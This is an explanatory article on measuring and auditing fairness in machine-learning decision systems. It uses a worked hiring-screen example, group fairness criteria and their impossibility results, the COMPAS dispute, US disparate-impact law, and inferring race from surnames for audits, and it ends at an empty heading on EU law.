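# Enforcing and Auditing Fairness in Machine Learning Systems

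## How a model's decisions can be unfair, and how that is put in numbers

Fairness in machine learning concerns models that help make decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, whom a bank lends to, or whose benefits claim an inspector reviews. Researchers study whether these models treat groups of people unequally, how to measure the inequality, and how to reduce it. Researchers debated similar questions about tests through the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in US employment, but the debate faded without agreement on a definition of fairness. It revived after the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 on COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the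 analysis.

### From a record to a decision

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "select" and "reject". It gives each case a score, then compares that score with a cut-off.

A job applicant's record might hold years of experience, degrees, past job titles and answers to a questionnaire. The model combines these values by a formula into a score, such as 0.62, which can often be read as the estimated probability that the applicant is qualified. During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the weights in the formula until the scores of past applicants match the labels on their records as closely as possible. A label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as "qualified" or "not qualified".

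A threshold then turns the score into a decision. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) writes the threshold as τ. The decision Ŷ is 1 (select) if the score is at least τ, and 0 (reject) otherwise. The applicant who scored 0.62 gets an interview if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

Using one threshold for everybody can still produce unequal selection rates, because if one group's scores are generally lower, a smaller share of its members will meet the threshold. Whether that is unfair depends largely on why the scores are lower.

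### Where unequal outcomes come from

One source of unfairness is the labels a model is trained on. An employer usually has a record of whom its recruiters chose, but rarely of who was qualified. If the recruiters turned away many qualified women, a model trained on their choices learns to reproduce their bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that a credit model can maximize overall profit and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data encode historical redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines. An ordinary accuracy test will not catch this kind of bias because the test labels share it, so a model that copied the recruiters perfectly would get a perfect score. The employer also can't easily check whether the rejected applicants were qualified, because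 it never saw them work.

Thin data on a group does damage in another way. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, says that automated hiring tools rest on data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers. As a result, Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues, they can shut out qualified people. That is an assertion in an opinion piece and comes with no measurement, but the mechanism is easy to see. Training minimizes total error over all the records. If 9,500 of 10,000 past applicants belong to one group, a formula that fits them well and misjudges the other 500 costs very little. Say that military experience predicts good work in the smaller group and hardly occurs in the larger one. The model then has a few dozen relevant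 cases and will estimate that weight badly. Scores for the smaller group follow true qualification less closely, and the threshold can cut off more of its qualified members. (Small numbers also make the measured gap itself noisy, which is why auditors need significance tests.)

Deleting the protected characteristic from the records, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", fails because, as Ferrara explains, other features encode the same information. These features are called proxies. Postcode can be a proxy for race, graduation year for age, and a gap in employment for sex. If the labels favour men, training will give employment gaps a negative weight because they help to predict the label, even though no column in the data records sex. Amazon had software for reviewing job applications that marked down résumés containing the word "women". Several weak proxies together can reveal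 group membership quite well, so deleting the strongest one or two may change little. Once the employer has deleted the characteristic everywhere, it also can no longer compute the gap between groups.

But some features that correlate with a group are legitimate. Ferrara gives the example of education level, which may correlate with gender and also matter for the task. Comparing selection rates cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from a legitimate feature or from bias. It can also miss bias if a model favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the effects cancel in the totals.

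Ferrara's thesis includes a check for whether features contribute differently to different groups' scores, which can happen even when the groups' selection rates match. It first uses Shapley values, a method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's score. A second model then predicts each person's group from those contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the contributions differ between groups. The check is strict, because even a legitimate feature will trigger it if that feature is more common in one group.

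### The screening example

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a model to screen 1,500 applicants from two groups, and someone knows which applicants were truly qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified | 500 | 150 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 105 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 45 |
| Unqualified and selected | 80 | 30 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 420 | 320 |
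| Selection rate | 480/1,000 = 0.48 | 135/500 = 0.27 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.80 | 105/150 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 80/500 = 0.16 | 30/350 = 0.086 |
| Precision | 400/480 = 0.83 | 105/135 = 0.78 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Group B's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of group A, which has the highest rate, giving 0.27/0.48 = 0.56. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified.

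The base rate, the share of a group that is truly qualified, also differs between the groups. It is 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B. A model that made no mistakes would select exactly the qualified people, so part of the gap in selection rates would remain, and the impact ratio would be 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

The actual model makes mistakes, and they fall unevenly on the two groups. A qualified applicant has a 30% chance of rejection in group B, against 20% in group A. An unqualified applicant in group A is almost twice as likely to be accepted as one in group B. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. The model is right about 82% of group A (820 of 1,000) and 85% of group B (425 of 500), so by that measure it serves group B better. Its accuracy is higher for group B because most people in that group are unqualified and the model rejects most of the group, which produces many correct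 rejections.

### Four criteria for groups, and one for individuals

Each of the usual fairness criteria requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 means "selected", Y = 1 means "qualified", and S is the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected, and anything after the bar is a condition.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

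P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

In the example, the selection rate is 0.48 for group A and 0.27 for group B. To match group A's rate, the model would have to select 240 people from group B instead of 135.

**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

Here the gap is 0.80 against 0.70. Selecting 15 more of group B's qualified applicants would close it.

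**Equalized odds** adds equal false positive rates, so the equation must hold for the qualified and for the unqualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The model fails on both counts. Closing the second gap requires selecting more unqualified people from group B or fewer from group A, so the criterion has little to do with raising quality.

**Predictive parity** requires equal precision:

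P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = B)

The gap between 0.83 and 0.78 is the smallest of the four failures. An employer that looks only at the people it selected will see two groups of nearly equal quality.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues make mistakes in two of these formulas. Their equation for predictive parity conditions on the true outcome, so it gives the true positive rate again. Their equation for equalized odds averages the two gaps with their signs, so gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 would average to zero. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

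Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so a workable requirement also sets a tolerance, the largest gap it allows. It must also specify a criterion, because a model generally cannot meet all four at once when base rates differ. Demographic parity is the only one of the four that ignores who is qualified, which is a weakness if the labels are accurate but can be an advantage if they record past prejudice.

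Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Two applicants with similar job-relevant records should receive similar scores or decisions. Somebody has to define "similar", and Benítez-Peña and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason practitioners use individual fairness less than the group criteria.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means basing a decision about someone on their protected characteristic, as when a model takes race as an input and lowers a person's score because of it. Disparate impact means that a facially neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Proxies and biased labels mostly lead to disparate impact, because they can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

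The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the part on employment, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out Black applicants and employees disproportionately. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claim now goes through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out before attacking the doctrine:

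1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The screening model's ratio is 0.56, and it would have to select 192 people from group B to reach 0.8. Failing the rule is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself settle whether a model is unfair. The flawless model, with a ratio of 0.60, would also fail, and the employer could answer that it selected every qualified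 applicant and nobody else.

The prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An engineer who corrects a model's impact ratio by treating the groups differently runs a similar risk.

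The Office of Legal Counsel takes that argument much further in a June 2026 opinion. It holds that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions, and that disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate-impact theory in their enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

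The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. An unconfirmed report, TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, dates the vote to 8 December 2026. Whether or not the guidelines are rescinded, disparate impact stays in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over it, so an employer has much the same reason as before to know its impact ratio.

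### Where to intervene, and who checks

A developer can try to close one of these gaps at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to past records of qualified people from group B. In-processing changes the training itself, typically by adding a penalty that grows with the gap, which trades some accuracy for a smaller gap. Post-processing changes the model's decisions but not the model, for instance by lowering group B's threshold. This takes little computation and works on any model that produces a score, but it explicitly uses group membership to make decisions, which raises the problem of disparate treatment. Most research has focused on training. Of 341 studies in a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues, 212 intervene in training, 123 in the data and 56 in the decisions, with some doing more than one.

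All of these are ways of enforcing fairness, which means changing a system so that it meets a stated requirement. Auditing means measuring whether the system meets it. Enforcement requires control over the data, the model or the threshold, but an audit requires only evidence, so a regulator, a journalist or a rejected applicant's lawyer can attempt one. In some audits, called black-box audits, the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. What an auditor can measure depends on which columns of the record are available. An auditor of the screening model who had each applicant's group and the decision could compute the selection rates and the impact ratio. The true positive rates, false positive rates and precision also require knowing who was qualified, and the employer will usually have no record of that for the 885 people it rejected.

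## Turning a fairness policy into a requirement that can be tested

An employer's policy might read: "The screening tool must not disadvantage any group." Nobody can test the screening model against that sentence as it stands. A tester would need to know which decision it covers, which people count, how to measure disadvantage and how much of it to allow. Each answer can change the verdict, so somebody has to write the answers down before the test. (Some recent systems use software to derive them from the policy text.)

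### Choices that come before the criterion

A fairness requirement has to specify which decision it governs. If a hiring model outputs "select" or "reject", recruiters may still override it or interview only the top fifty names on its list, so equal selection rates at the model's threshold don't guarantee equal interview rates.

The population used to calculate the ratio matters as much. Suppose a knock-out question about weekend work, rather than the model, had turned away 100 of the 500 applicants in group B. Group B's impact ratio is still 0.56 over everyone who applied. Its selection rate is 135 out of 400 over the people the model scored, which raises the ratio to 0.70, though the same people get interviews.

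"Any group" includes groups too small to test reliably. Two sexes, five racial categories and two age bands make 20 combinations, and some will contain only a dozen applicants. In a group of 12, one decision moves the selection rate by about eight percentage points. Ferrara finds that in small intersectional groups, standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large ones. The combinations still need checking, because a model can have acceptable selection rates for women and for Black applicants and still reject most Black women. A workable requirement sets a minimum group size for a pass-or-fail verdict and has the employer report the figures for smaller groups without a verdict.

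The tolerance can be a ratio or a difference, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give an impact ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only one percentage point. Rates of 0.90 and 0.75 give a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the second group is rejected two and a half times as often as the first.

Closing a gap may also reduce accuracy, and the employer should say in advance how large a reduction it will accept. Lenders face the same question when they look for models with smaller disparities. The screening model correctly classifies about 83% of the 1,500 applicants, so a limit of one percentage point permits 15 more errors overall. Selecting 15 more qualified people from group B would equalize the true positive rates and remove 15 errors, so the employer could also select up to 30 more unqualified people from that group and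 stay within the limit.

These are decisions about how much weight to give different people's interests, and engineers will make them by default if nobody else does. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook, now Meta, separated the normative question of how a system should trade off people's interests from the empirical question of whether it achieves that trade-off. Whoever is responsible for the hiring policy should answer the normative question, and an analyst can answer the empirical one.

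### Why the criteria conflict

The flawless model, which selects exactly the qualified people, has a true positive rate of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and a precision of 1 in both groups. It therefore meets equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but its impact ratio is 0.60, so it fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule. To meet the four-fifths rule, the employer would have to select an additional 50 unqualified people from group B or reject 125 qualified people from group A.

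Once a model makes mistakes, equalized odds and predictive parity come apart too. Write p for a group's base rate, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. Out of the whole group, the model selects a share pT who are qualified and a share (1 − p)F who are not. Precision is the qualified part of that total:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an engineer achieves equalized odds exactly, with T = 0.80 and F = 0.16 in both groups. Precision in group A is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.08) = 0.83. In group B it is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.112) = 0.68. Precision differs only because the base rates differ. A larger share of group B is unqualified, so the same 16% error rate produces proportionally more false positives.

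In the table below, group A's selection rate stays at 0.48 and its precision at 0.83. Group B's true positive rate stays at 0.80, so the model always selects 120 qualified people from that group. The table varies only the number of unqualified people the model selects from group B.

| What group B's figures achieve, besides equal opportunity | Unqualified selected | False positive rate | Precision | Impact ratio |
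| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive parity | 24 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Equalized odds | 56 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Four-fifths rule | 72 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | 120 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general result by rearranging the formula:

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × T

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates (p), they cannot have both the same false positive rate (F) and the same true positive rate (T). The one exception is a model that never selects an unqualified person, because its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates.

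Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is pT + (1 − p)F, or F + p(T − F), where p is the share of the group that is qualified, T is the selection rate among qualified people, and F is the selection rate among unqualified people. Equalized odds requires T and F to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the groups' selection rates can then match only when T = F, which means the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

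Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version of this result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 62% of the people in each group who score 0.62 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people in both groups have the same average score as each other. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly.

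The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let y be the average score of the qualified and x that of the unqualified. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

In group A, with a base rate of 0.5, this means x = 1 − y. In group B, with a base rate of 0.3, it means x = 0.43(1 − y). So if qualified people average 0.80 in both groups, unqualified people must average 0.20 in group A and about 0.09 in group B. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

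Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a particular model may still fail them. Allowing a tolerance does not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it also covers a panel of human recruiters.

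### The COMPAS dispute

Both results came out of the dispute over COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as "higher risk". A "positive" is a higher-risk label, so a false positive is the error that hurts the defendant.

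| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − T) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its defence on the precision, so both sides could cite rows of the same table. Northpointe argued that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for either race. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no predictive bias by race. ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the view of the judge who uses the score, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of a wrong label.

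This follows from the formula. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their higher base rate would put precision at 70% for them, against 59% for white defendants. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that errors were equally common in both groups, and got precision of 69% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Keeping precision equal while matching the false positive rates looks much worse, because Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

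The gap followed from the base rates once precision was roughly equal, but it still disadvantaged Black defendants who would not have reoffended. If every higher-risk label added a year to a defendant's sentence, they would serve on average about 11 weeks more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

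The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica had processed the two-year data. The error does not affect the algebra. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

### Choosing a criterion

The choice of fairness metric should depend heavily on how much the employer trusts its labels of who was qualified. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all assume those labels are correct. Suppose that 200 people in group B were really qualified, but past recruiters' prejudice left only 150 with that label. A model that selects 120 of the 150 and none of the other 50 has a measured true positive rate of 0.80, but the real rate is 0.60. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so this error can't corrupt it. Chouldechova considers it well suited to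 employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. However, an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. Reaching it may also require different thresholds for the two groups, which carries legal risk and, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out, breaks individual fairness because two similar applicants can get different decisions.

When labels are in doubt, finding better ones is often the more useful response. Arrest records are poor evidence of who offended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test based on arrests will give misleading results. Developers of risk scores sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe those records are less biased. An employer could replace recruiters'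 past choices as the label with work sample results, or with grades from assessors who don't see applicants' names.

When the labels are good, there is a strong argument for error-rate criteria. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped propose equalized odds and equal opportunity, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Which error to equalize depends on which one does the harm. For COMPAS it was the false positive, while in hiring it is the false negative, when the model rejects a qualified person, which is the error that equal opportunity equalizes.

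Predictive parity and calibration require a decision or score to mean the same thing in each group. If a score of 0.62 means a different chance of being qualified in each of two groups, a recruiter who knows this has a reason to treat equal scores differently by group. But calibration alone gives applicants little protection. A bank that scores people only by postcode can have well-calibrated scores and use them to refuse creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods, which is close to how redlining worked.

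For the screening model, equal opportunity measured on independently graded labels is a reasonable main requirement. The impact ratio, which needs no labels, can serve as a warning sign.

### The objection that formal criteria do harm

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against equalizing error rates across groups. A group's false positive rate depends both on the threshold applied to it and on how risk is distributed among its members. When that distribution differs between groups, applying the same threshold to everyone will produce different error rates, so a gap in error rates does not show discrimination.

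They use the Broward County data to show the harm of forcing the rates to be equal. Suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is then to detain Black defendants from a risk of 31% and white defendants from 17%. (The paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) Courts would jail white defendants at fairly low risk and release Black defendants at higher risk, whose victims are likely to live in Black communities. An engineer could also equalize the rates by making the model worse, having it ignore information about Black defendants until its AUC for them falls from 0.76 to 0.57. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

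Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument in a longer paper with the same title. They prove that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that is worse on both counts than one the college could have designed directly. They argue that policymakers should start from the consequences they want. They also mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates.

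The alternative in the 2018 paper is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This depends on good estimates, which are hard to get in hiring. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) favours treating equal risks equally where the true probabilities are known, as with randomized security searches, and gives "successful" job candidates as an example of an outcome that is hard to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that biased labels have no easy remedy, and that different thresholds may be justified when an error costs one group more. Their argument is stronger against forcing error rates to be equal whatever the consequences than against using a gap between them as a reason to investigate. The postcode-only bank would apply one threshold to calibrated scores, but comparing true positive rates could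 still reveal the creditworthy people it refused.

Another objection is that the base rates may themselves result from injustice. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) observes that a prior criminal record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment by the courts and other institutions. In the screening example, worse schools might explain why 30% of group B is qualified, compared with 50% of group A. A model can satisfy equal opportunity without correcting for that difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a model is not unfair for accurately reflecting an existing difference, and that altering its scores may be a poor way to reduce it. This is partly right for an employer, which can recruit more widely or train people without making its model less accurate. But their argument depends on the measured difference being real, and an employer whose labels come from its own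 recruiters doesn't know whether it is.

### A written specification

For the screening model, the policy sentence could become the following page. The numbers are illustrative, and another employer could defend different ones.

| Item | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | The model's "select" or "reject" at the threshold in live use. The analyst reports recruiters' overrides separately. |
| Population | Everyone who applies, including people whom a knock-out question removes before scoring. |
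| Groups | A and B, and each of them split by sex and by age (under 40, 40 and over). Groups with fewer than 50 qualified applicants get a reported figure but no verdict. |
| Label | "Qualified" means that two assessors, who see neither the applicant's group nor the model's score, agree that the application meets the written job criteria. They grade all applications, including rejected ones. |
| Criterion | Equal opportunity. |
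| Tolerance | A gap in true positive rates of at most 0.05 from the highest group. The model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies at or below 0.05 and fails if it lies above. Otherwise the result is "undecided", and the analyst adds the next hiring round. A second "undecided" counts as a fail. |
| Alarm | An impact ratio below 0.8 triggers a review of whether the model's features are job-related, and a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. |
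| Also reported | False positive rates and precision, with no pass mark. |
| Cost limit | Overall accuracy may fall from 83% to 82%, measured on the assessors' labels. |
| Permitted fixes | Changes to the data, the features or the training. Group-specific thresholds need written legal approval. |
| Responsibility | The head of hiring sets the criterion and tolerance and signs them. An analyst outside the model's team runs the test. |
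| Timing | Before launch, after every retraining and every six months. After a fail, recruiters read all applications themselves until the model passes. |

The current model would be rated "undecided". Its gap is 0.10, but with 150 qualified people in group B, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 either way would take roughly 4,000 graded applicants, so an employer that wants a tight tolerance has to grade enough applicants to check it.

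A bad specification often requires "no bias" or every fairness criterion at once, which no model can deliver when base rates differ. One that requires equal accuracy can be worse, because it looks testable but doesn't show which group's qualified members the model rejects. Labels that record the recruiters' own past decisions, or that exist only for people the employer hired, are also a bad sign. The date on the document matters too, because an employer that picks its criterion and tolerance after seeing the results can nearly always find a pair that the model passes.

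## Finding out who belongs to which group and measuring the gap

The specification for the screening model has two assessors decide who is qualified, but it assumes the analyst knows whether each applicant belongs to group A or B. Often nobody has recorded this. The employer can ask applicants, look them up in someone else's records, or infer their group from their names and addresses.

### Asking applicants, or looking them up

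Asking people their race, sex and age is the most accurate method when they answer, but many don't. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a company whose models screen applicants for large employers, and found that race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. Some may never have seen the question, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask it.

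Missing answers can bias the measured gap as well as shrink the sample. Suppose that 100 of the 135 selected applicants in group B state their group, but only 150 of the 365 rejected ones do. The analyst then measures a selection rate of 100/250, or 0.40, when the true rate is 0.27. If the answers from group A are representative, the measured impact ratio is 0.83 and the model passes the four-fifths rule. An employer can reduce this risk by asking applicants for their group on the application form, before anyone knows the outcome, and storing the answers where neither recruiters nor the model can see them. Banks often keep group data away from their modellers too.

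Employers in the United States can still ask applicants for their race and sex, but they are losing one official reason to maintain a system for doing so. Since 1966, the EEOC had required companies to report the race and sex of their workers, and it used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. The commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end the requirement (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). It had covered tens of thousands of companies (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies*, 2026). The reports counted employees rather than applicants, so they could not have been used to calculate an impact ratio for a screening model.

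Linking means matching applicants to a file that already contains the characteristic. North Carolina, like most other Southern states, asks voters for their race when they register, and it publishes the file. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, linked that file to a commercial one with more precise voter locations. They lost 22% of the records because race was missing or the link failed, even though both files listed voters. An employer's list would probably match worse because it would include people from other states, people who never registered and noncitizens, and the share of people left unmatched will differ between groups.

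### Inferring race from a surname and an address

US law bars lenders from discriminating by race, but for most credit other than mortgages it also bars them from collecting an applicant's race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how regulators inferred race instead, most prominently in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics disputed whether guesses about race could support the large penalties in these cases.

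The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial mix of people with a given surname, which the US census publishes, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

For example, an applicant might have a surname whose bearers are 60% Black and 40% White, and might live in a district with 0.01% of the country's Black population and 0.03% of its White population.

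| | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people with the surname | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of that population living in the district | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Product | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Product divided by the sum of both | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant was probably Black, but adding the address lowers the probability to 33%. The second row is the share of all Black people who live in the district. It is easy to use the share of the district's residents who are Black by mistake, which would count the racial make-up of the country twice. A variant of the method also multiplies in how common the applicant's first name is in each group.

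Multiplying the two factors is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan and colleagues point out that the census category "Asian" breaks this assumption, because it combines people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other origins who have different surnames and live in different places. The census surname list also leaves out names with fewer than 100 bearers, which excludes many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Job applicants are also not a random sample of the country, so an employer that knows the racial mix of its applicant pool should use that instead of the national mix.

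BISG labelled about 85% of Florida voters correctly, according to *STRATA* (2025), and between 76% and 80% of North Carolina voters, according to McCartan and colleagues. These overall figures don't show how error rates differ by race. Xin and colleagues applied the variant that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and gave each one the most probable label. The 74% accuracy they report for Black voters is the share of voters labelled Black who were Black. Of the 433,825 voters who had described themselves as Black, the method labelled only 65% correctly and labelled 32% as White.

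### What wrong labels do to the measured gap

Suppose a proxy classifies 87% of applicants correctly but puts 100 members of group A into group B and 100 members of group B into group A. Each measured group now contains members of both. If the misclassified people have the same selection rates as the rest of their true group, the measured rate falls from 0.48 to 0.459 for group A and rises from 0.27 to 0.312 for group B. The impact ratio therefore rises from 0.56 to 0.68.

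However, the people a proxy misclassifies are seldom typical of their group. BISG tends to misclassify members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White, and those people may also have the kind of records that a hiring model scores highly. Suppose the model selected 50 of the 100 people the proxy moved out of group B, and only 20 of the 100 it moved in. The measured selection rates become 0.51 and 0.21 and their ratio 0.41, so the same number of errors now exaggerates the gap.

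Both effects appear in the study by Xin and colleagues, who matched North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of their age, gender and ZIP code. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Blending alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. With inferred race, the gap was $3.42, because premiums and labelling errors both depend on where people live. The method is more likely to label White voters as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums are higher. After adjustment for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, inferred race slightly understated the unadjusted gap.

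An analyst can avoid forcing everyone into one group by using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant in the example counts as one-third of a Black person and two-thirds of a White person. But this can hide a gap between the groups. Suppose 300 applicants have that surname and live in similar districts, and 100 are Black and 200 White. The model selects 20 of the Black applicants and 100 of the White ones, for rates of 0.20 and 0.50. Weighting attributes a third of the 120 selections to the Black applicants, giving 40 out of 100, and the other 80 to the 200 White applicants. Both estimated rates are 0.40, so the measured gap is zero. Weighting can detect differences between surnames and between places, but it misses any difference between people who share both. McCartan and colleagues show that weighting therefore understates a gap whenever one group does worse at every combination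 of surname and place.

The understatement can be large. In the North Carolina file, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, but the most popular method of estimating this gap from BISG probabilities gave 24.1 points. McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5 points from the same probabilities. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded traits. This assumption is reasonable for party registration, but it would fail for a recruiter or model that reacts to names.

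For the screening model, inferred race is good enough to flag a possible gap but too weak to decide whether the model passes or fails. If some applicants stated their race, the analyst should also infer it for them and compare the gap measured with inferred race to the gap measured with stated race. The difference shows roughly how far off the proxy is, at least for people willing to answer.

### What EU law permits

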